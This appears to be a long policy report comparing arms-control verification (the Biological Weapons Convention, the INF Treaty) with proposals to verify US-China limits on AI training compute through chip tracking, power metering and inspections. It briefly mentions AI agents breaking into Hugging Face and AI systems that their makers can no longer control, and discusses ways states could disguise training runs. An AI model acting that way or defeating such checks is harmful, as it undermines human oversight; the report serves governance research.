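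The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making or keeping biological agents in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Whether a laboratory may legally keep a microbe can therefore depend on what its scientists intend to do with it. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints, but the final text provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another can consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

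The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug business. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

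Insiders revealed most of the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. Until they spoke, Western governments had badly underestimated the programme, so an agreement that relied on spying alone could not have worked.

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The historian Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by passing false reports of a secret American programme through double agents. How much those reports mattered is uncertain, because the Soviet Union had other reasons to continue its own programme. Its generals wanted the weapons, and leading biologists wanted money for a science that had suffered under Stalin.

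Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites as part of an exchange of visits and found no weapons programme. Inspections in the 1970s might therefore have reassured honest Soviet officials as well as exposed dishonest ones. But Alibek says his superiors still wanted a report that accused the Americans, and inspections could not have reassured officials who preferred to be suspicious.

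In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain made another attempt to build confidence by agreeing to allow visits to one another's sites. The arrangement broke down after a few years, largely over access to Russia's military laboratories.

The members of the convention meanwhile began negotiating a protocol to add the missing checks. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. Its negotiators said the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Weeks later, The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects that an outsider could easily have mistaken for weapons research. Such projects were a reason for other countries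 to want visits as well as for the United States to refuse them.

The American objection was serious, because small biological sites are easy to hide. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, imperfect checks are enough if they make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. The protocol would at least have given investigators a right to visit a place like Sverdlovsk.

Without the protocol, states can still take complaints to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted against an investigation. Russia's evidence was poor, but the vote also showed that the procedure depends on politics. Governments that distrusted the Council had no reason to be convinced by its decision.

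The members are now trying again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group held the next-to-last session of a four-year process in August and had five days of negotiations left to agree on its recommendations. These cover verification, scientific advice, transparency and help for countries under attack. Delegates had made the most progress on a body to review new science. They still disagreed over exports, because some states want easier access to materials and expertise while others want to keep the right to refuse it. The recommendations go to a conference of all the members in 2027, which by custom decides by consensus, so one government can block a change.

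Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have kept its ban for 50 years. But as Cross and Carus argue, few countries saw much use for these weapons anyway. The Soviet Union did want them, and the convention neither stopped it nor gave anyone a way to prove what it was doing.

### An agreement with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did much better. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Satellites could not keep track of the many missiles that travelled on lorries and could move at night, so both sides needed inspections.

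Coe and Vaynman describe how the negotiations almost failed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. From 1986 they worked on a narrower plan in which inspectors would watch one missile factory in each country, using a sensor that could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy hid more incompetence than strength, so they had less to fear from inspections.

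The treaty had advantages that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. A missile is a large object with no civilian use, and once both sides had destroyed theirs, finding even one would have proved a violation. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed who would win a war. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union might hide some and signed anyway. A hidden advance in AI might matter much more, as Aschenbrenner argues.

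Inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. American officials later said that Russia had begun developing a banned missile in the mid-2000s, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The timing suggests that inspections had helped both sides comply, but relations were also getting worse, so either the end of inspections or the worsening relations could have caused any breach.

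### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no comparable agreement on AI. Their governments held their first talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

At a meeting in Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement included no way to check compliance, and it still allows AI to influence the decision indirectly, for example by producing the warning that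 a president has a few minutes to judge.

The next talks took place under President Trump, as part of trade negotiations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive. At a summit in Washington days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

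The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why a channel might be useful. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power network in the same way, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so a call would reassure Beijing only if it came with evidence, such as the company's records of what its agents had done. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks how the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

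Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting mentions this, so the public has only Bessent's description. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement both as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as a person's involvement before either side launches a "major military operation". If a general ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy only the second version.

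Neither government agreed in Shenzhen, or at any earlier meeting, to slow the development of AI. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump declared during his visit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Chinese and American officials have continued to talk. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that their next AI dialogue was set for 27 November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two armed forces held talks in early November on how to avoid misunderstandings in a crisis, and the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up a plan for "strategic stability".

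China also has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier as a way to coordinate rules for AI and share the technology with poorer countries. It could eventually set common safety standards, but its purpose is to spread AI more evenly, not to limit what the leading countries build.

### First steps or substitutes?

Supporters of these talks can point out that nuclear arms control also began modestly. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments and first pushed them toward arms control, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They later agreed to legally binding limits on their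 missiles, and then to inspections. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal 2020) says that verified agreements arguably prevented a worse arms race.

But almost nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on missiles in 1972. In that time the Soviet Union increased its intercontinental missiles from about 100 to more than 1,500. The hotline may have made accidental war less likely, but it did not slow the arms race.

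The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964 but failed to agree. They succeeded in 1972 largely because each could by then count the other's missiles from space. Missiles had also become easier to tell from civilian rockets, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos. These changes were probably necessary, but they were not enough on their own, because governments also have to want an agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) first asks why adversaries choose to negotiate at all.

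Several observers think the United States and China do not want limits on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, expects the two governments to manage accidents instead. He thinks they may also agree on how to test models and who may use the most dangerous ones.

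The United States and China might agree to limit open weights long before they agree to slow AI development, because restricting who can use the models would leave both countries free to compete. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the Cold War superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping AI that finds software flaws away from criminals and smaller states. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to their country's most advanced models.

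Rules about conduct, such as keeping a human in command, are also easier for states to accept than limits on capability, because no state has to open its laboratories to inspectors. For this reason, the political scientists who compared the 24 technologies recommend such rules for AI. But other countries may learn of a violation only after it has caused harm. That delay might be tolerable when a drone fires without permission, but it would make the rules a poor defence against a system that its makers could no longer control.

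So far, the United States and China have held talks instead of agreeing to limits on AI. The talks have produced a channel whose details are unclear and an unwritten promise that nobody can check, while both countries continue to build more capable systems. They are still worth having even if no treaty follows, because a misunderstood accident could be disastrous. The most promising idea, which Bessent mentioned before Shenzhen, is to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese experts came to trust the same tests, their governments could base a limit on them, though each would still need a way to know which models the other had built.

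## Can compliance be checked?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, measure electricity use and question staff, but they cannot see how capable its AI models are. Most verification plans therefore limit compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, although it is an imperfect guide to capability.

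Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, would take nearly 8,000 years to reach that limit, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts. The run would therefore draw about 29 megawatts, enough to power more than 20,000 American homes, which is hard to hide.

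In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as fast-improving algorithms and training runs spread over many small sites. They expect rules on AI in weapons to remain hard to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. They thought inspectors with enough access could verify many agreements soon, but that most of the technical methods needed years of research.

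| Check | What an inspector would learn | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips a known data centre has | Possible now, with the owner's consent |
| Locating chips remotely | Roughly where each chip is | Nvidia reportedly says it can do this |
| Reports of large training runs | What a developer says it has trained | In use in the European Union |
| Power meters and network taps | Whether activity matches the report | Simulations and prototypes |
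| Re-running work in a neutral data centre | Whether the report is true | A pilot of re-running; the neutral centre is only proposed |
| Satellites and spying | Where large secret sites are | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Ready to set up |

### Counting and locating chips

Because so few companies can make advanced chips, an agreement could require each new chip to be tracked from the factory to a registered data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms supply their memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips with nuclear material, because both are countable and come from a concentrated supply chain.

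Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for more than 30 runs like the one above, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites a precedent from arms control, a treaty that allowed a limited number of inspections to count specific weapons.

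A chip could also help prove its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This reveals only a rough location, which a government may find easier to accept than a visit. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

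The United States may soon require something like this for exports. The proposed Chip Security Act would accept inspections, companies' own statements or location signals as evidence that nobody had smuggled a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Yet Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the act.

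The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an earlier draft of the act called for "periodic" rather than surprise audits, which could give a smuggler time to move chips. A larger limit is that the act concerns American exports, so it would give China no information about data centres in the United States and would not cover the chips that Chinese companies make for themselves.

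### Checking what a data centre computes

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal how they are used, but governments can ask developers to report this. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

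These reports go to a developer's own government, and a rival state has little reason to believe what that government passes on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that even the planned US–China channel for AI incidents would first need rules in both countries requiring companies to report incidents.

Inspectors could check an operator's report by adding up the chip-hours it accounts for. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours available in 100 days, and the banned run would take about 69 million. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 95% of that time, only 12 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, far too few for the run.

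An operator will not want to show a rival its code to prove this. Harack and colleagues propose that it instead give inspectors a cryptographic commitment for each job, a short string computed from the code and data. The string does not reveal the code or data, but it would no longer match them if the operator later changed either. Inspectors would choose some jobs to examine in a neutral data centre that the two states had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the code and data matched the commitment, re-run part of the job, check it against the rules and release only the verdict.

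Inspectors would need to re-run only a small share of jobs. If the operator had misreported 300 jobs and inspectors picked 1% of all jobs at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the misreported ones. This assumes that re-running a misreported job reliably exposes the lie, which nobody has shown against a government determined to cheat.

The commitments also have to come from equipment that both sides trust. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner and can prove which code ran. New features of this kind would take years to spread, and a rival could not rule out hidden functions, because examining a chip's whole structure destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices, which might take only months to design and install. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working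 paper from the research organisation RAND, however, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect states to be able to get around both kinds of equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

Engineers are now building prototypes. Amodo, a hardware company, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network taps (devices that copy passing data) on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The device would have to cover every outside connection. All this work is much smaller in scale than a 29,000-chip training run.

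A power meter would reveal fewer secrets. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's supply. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small experiments, that disguise also made training take 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute. These results are encouraging but need testing in a real data centre, where other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

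If the connections between groups of chips were limited, inspectors might not need to examine the chips' work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with slow links to the outside. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Where no check gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This is the most reliable method and the most expensive, because owners lose all legitimate use of the chips.

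### Secret sites and the people who know about them

All these checks apply to data centres that inspectors know about. Satellites can help find the others, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, from satellite images, but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips may have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips can fit in a shipping container. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single public test. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out that a state had deliberately hidden a site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

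People who work at a secret site might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying the methods most ready to use, because they need no new technology. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for inspectors to focus on them.

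Informants may still come forward very late. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the ban. A small, loyal team could keep a secret for longer, and there will be fewer people to inform on a project if AI systems do most of its research.

### How long a threshold lasts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If they improve threefold a year, the capability that took 29,000 chips will take about 1,100 after three years. A developer willing to wait 300 days instead of 100 would need only about 360.

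That later run would use about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a ban on runs above 10^26 would no longer cover it. To keep covering the same capability, states would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The 12 million unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example would now be enough for four such runs, so the operator would also have to account for about 99% of its computing instead of 95%.

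Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The central estimate is close to a threefold improvement each year. The table applies both ends of the interval to the 29,000-chip run.

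| Improvement each year | Chips needed after three years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 4,900 | 1.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 1,100 | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 200 | 8 months | 2 years |

On these figures, it would take between eight months and just under two years for the run to fall below the size that satellites reliably detect. Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several important advances depends on the scale of training, so the decline could be slower for a small secret project. It could be faster if AI systems speed up the research.

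States could set a lower limit from the start, but it would be harder to enforce because smaller runs need fewer chips. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Over 100 days, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 290,000 chips, and a run of 10^24 would take about 290.

They could also restrict research into better algorithms, as MIRI proposes, but this is even harder to check. Scher reports that about half the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. He considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable. But researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at large scale, so inspectors might catch those tests even if they missed the discovery.

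### What an inspector can see in biology

Dangerous work in biology does not require anything as scarce and easy to count as the advanced chips that dangerous AI work requires. Inspectors can measure uranium and check whether any is missing, but microbes reproduce, so the size of a stock today is little guide to its size next month. A few people can do dangerous work in an ordinary laboratory, with equipment that hospitals and vaccine makers also use. Companies also regard their microbes and production methods as trade secrets, which is one reason the United States objected to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

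Iraq shows how much access inspectors may need. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations gave its inspectors wide powers to search the country. They grew suspicious because Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents, and revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. It had claimed that its main factory for these agents made animal feed. The inspectors succeeded, but they needed four years in a defeated country under sanctions, and no great power would accept such searches.

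Governments can monitor some research without searching every laboratory. Orders for synthetic DNA can reveal a customer who wants part of a dangerous organism, though current checks have gaps and a state can make its own DNA. Grant records show which work is publicly funded, but not what private investors or secret military budgets support. Publications show which teams have which skills, and a team that suddenly stops publishing may deserve a closer look.

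The laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are also easy to identify, because they need special air filters and waste treatment. Global BioLabs, a research project that maps them, counted 51 operating in 2023. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange information about such sites every year, but many do not send it and nobody verifies it. A state could also do forbidden work somewhere less safe.

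These methods are more likely to catch a reckless scientist or a terrorist than a government. They work best for a narrow ban on something that needs unusual supplies. Mirror bacteria may be a good example, since making them would require large amounts of mirror-image molecules that few other projects use.

### Openness makes checking both easier and harder

Inspectors can get information from open research without any state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already studies scientific publications, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. When DeepSeek published its R1 model and training method, foreign governments could examine what a leading Chinese developer had achieved. Published research also shows how fast algorithms are improving. If the best methods were secret, states might set a limit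 designed to catch training runs that use 29,000 chips, when a rival using those methods needed only 1,100.

But the published research that gives inspectors advance notice also helps hidden projects, which can use every published improvement. Published weights help them even more. An agreement can restrict only what developers have not yet released, since nobody can recall released weights. Someone who starts with a downloaded model needs to do only the further training. MIRI's draft would limit further training to 10^23 operations, which 29 chips could perform in 100 days. Each stronger open model therefore makes small groups of hidden chips more important.

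States could require developers to submit research for review before publishing it, as Scher suggests. This would slow the spread of new methods, but governments would see less of one another's work and might suspect secret weapons programs, as Georgii Flerov did when American physicists stopped publishing. Showing new methods to inspectors but not to the public would ease this problem, provided the inspectors did not leak them.

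### Is this good enough?

Optimists argue, in line with Coe and Vaynman's model, that verification only has to make cheating a bad bet, not impossible. A government planning a secret run must obtain the chips, power them and keep its staff quiet, and a single mistake could expose it. Three independent checks that each had a 40% chance of catching it would together have about a 78% chance. Even an agreement that worked for only two or three years would give researchers time to improve safety and engineers time to build better checks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.

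Sceptics reply that time may run out before the checks are ready. At a threefold rate, the example run would shrink to 1,000 chips in less than the five years Harack and colleagues allow for preparation. The three checks may not be independent either, since a government careful enough to fool the meters would probably watch its staff closely too. Judging what a model can do is also harder than measuring uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector must be as capable as the people she inspects to judge a model's capability, but not to measure material. The same paper uses Iran's nuclear programme to show that inspectors can find a violation decades before it has consequences. If a secret lead in superintelligence would be decisive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner believes, few governments would accept a 22% chance of missing it.

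The optimists are more persuasive that compliance can be checked under a short-term agreement on the very largest training runs, between governments that let inspectors in, but the sceptics have the better argument about a lasting limit on capability, a ban on research, or biological work that a government wants to hide. States could begin counting chips before they agree on any limit. If they wait, the stock of unregistered chips will keep growing while the number needed for a dangerous model falls.
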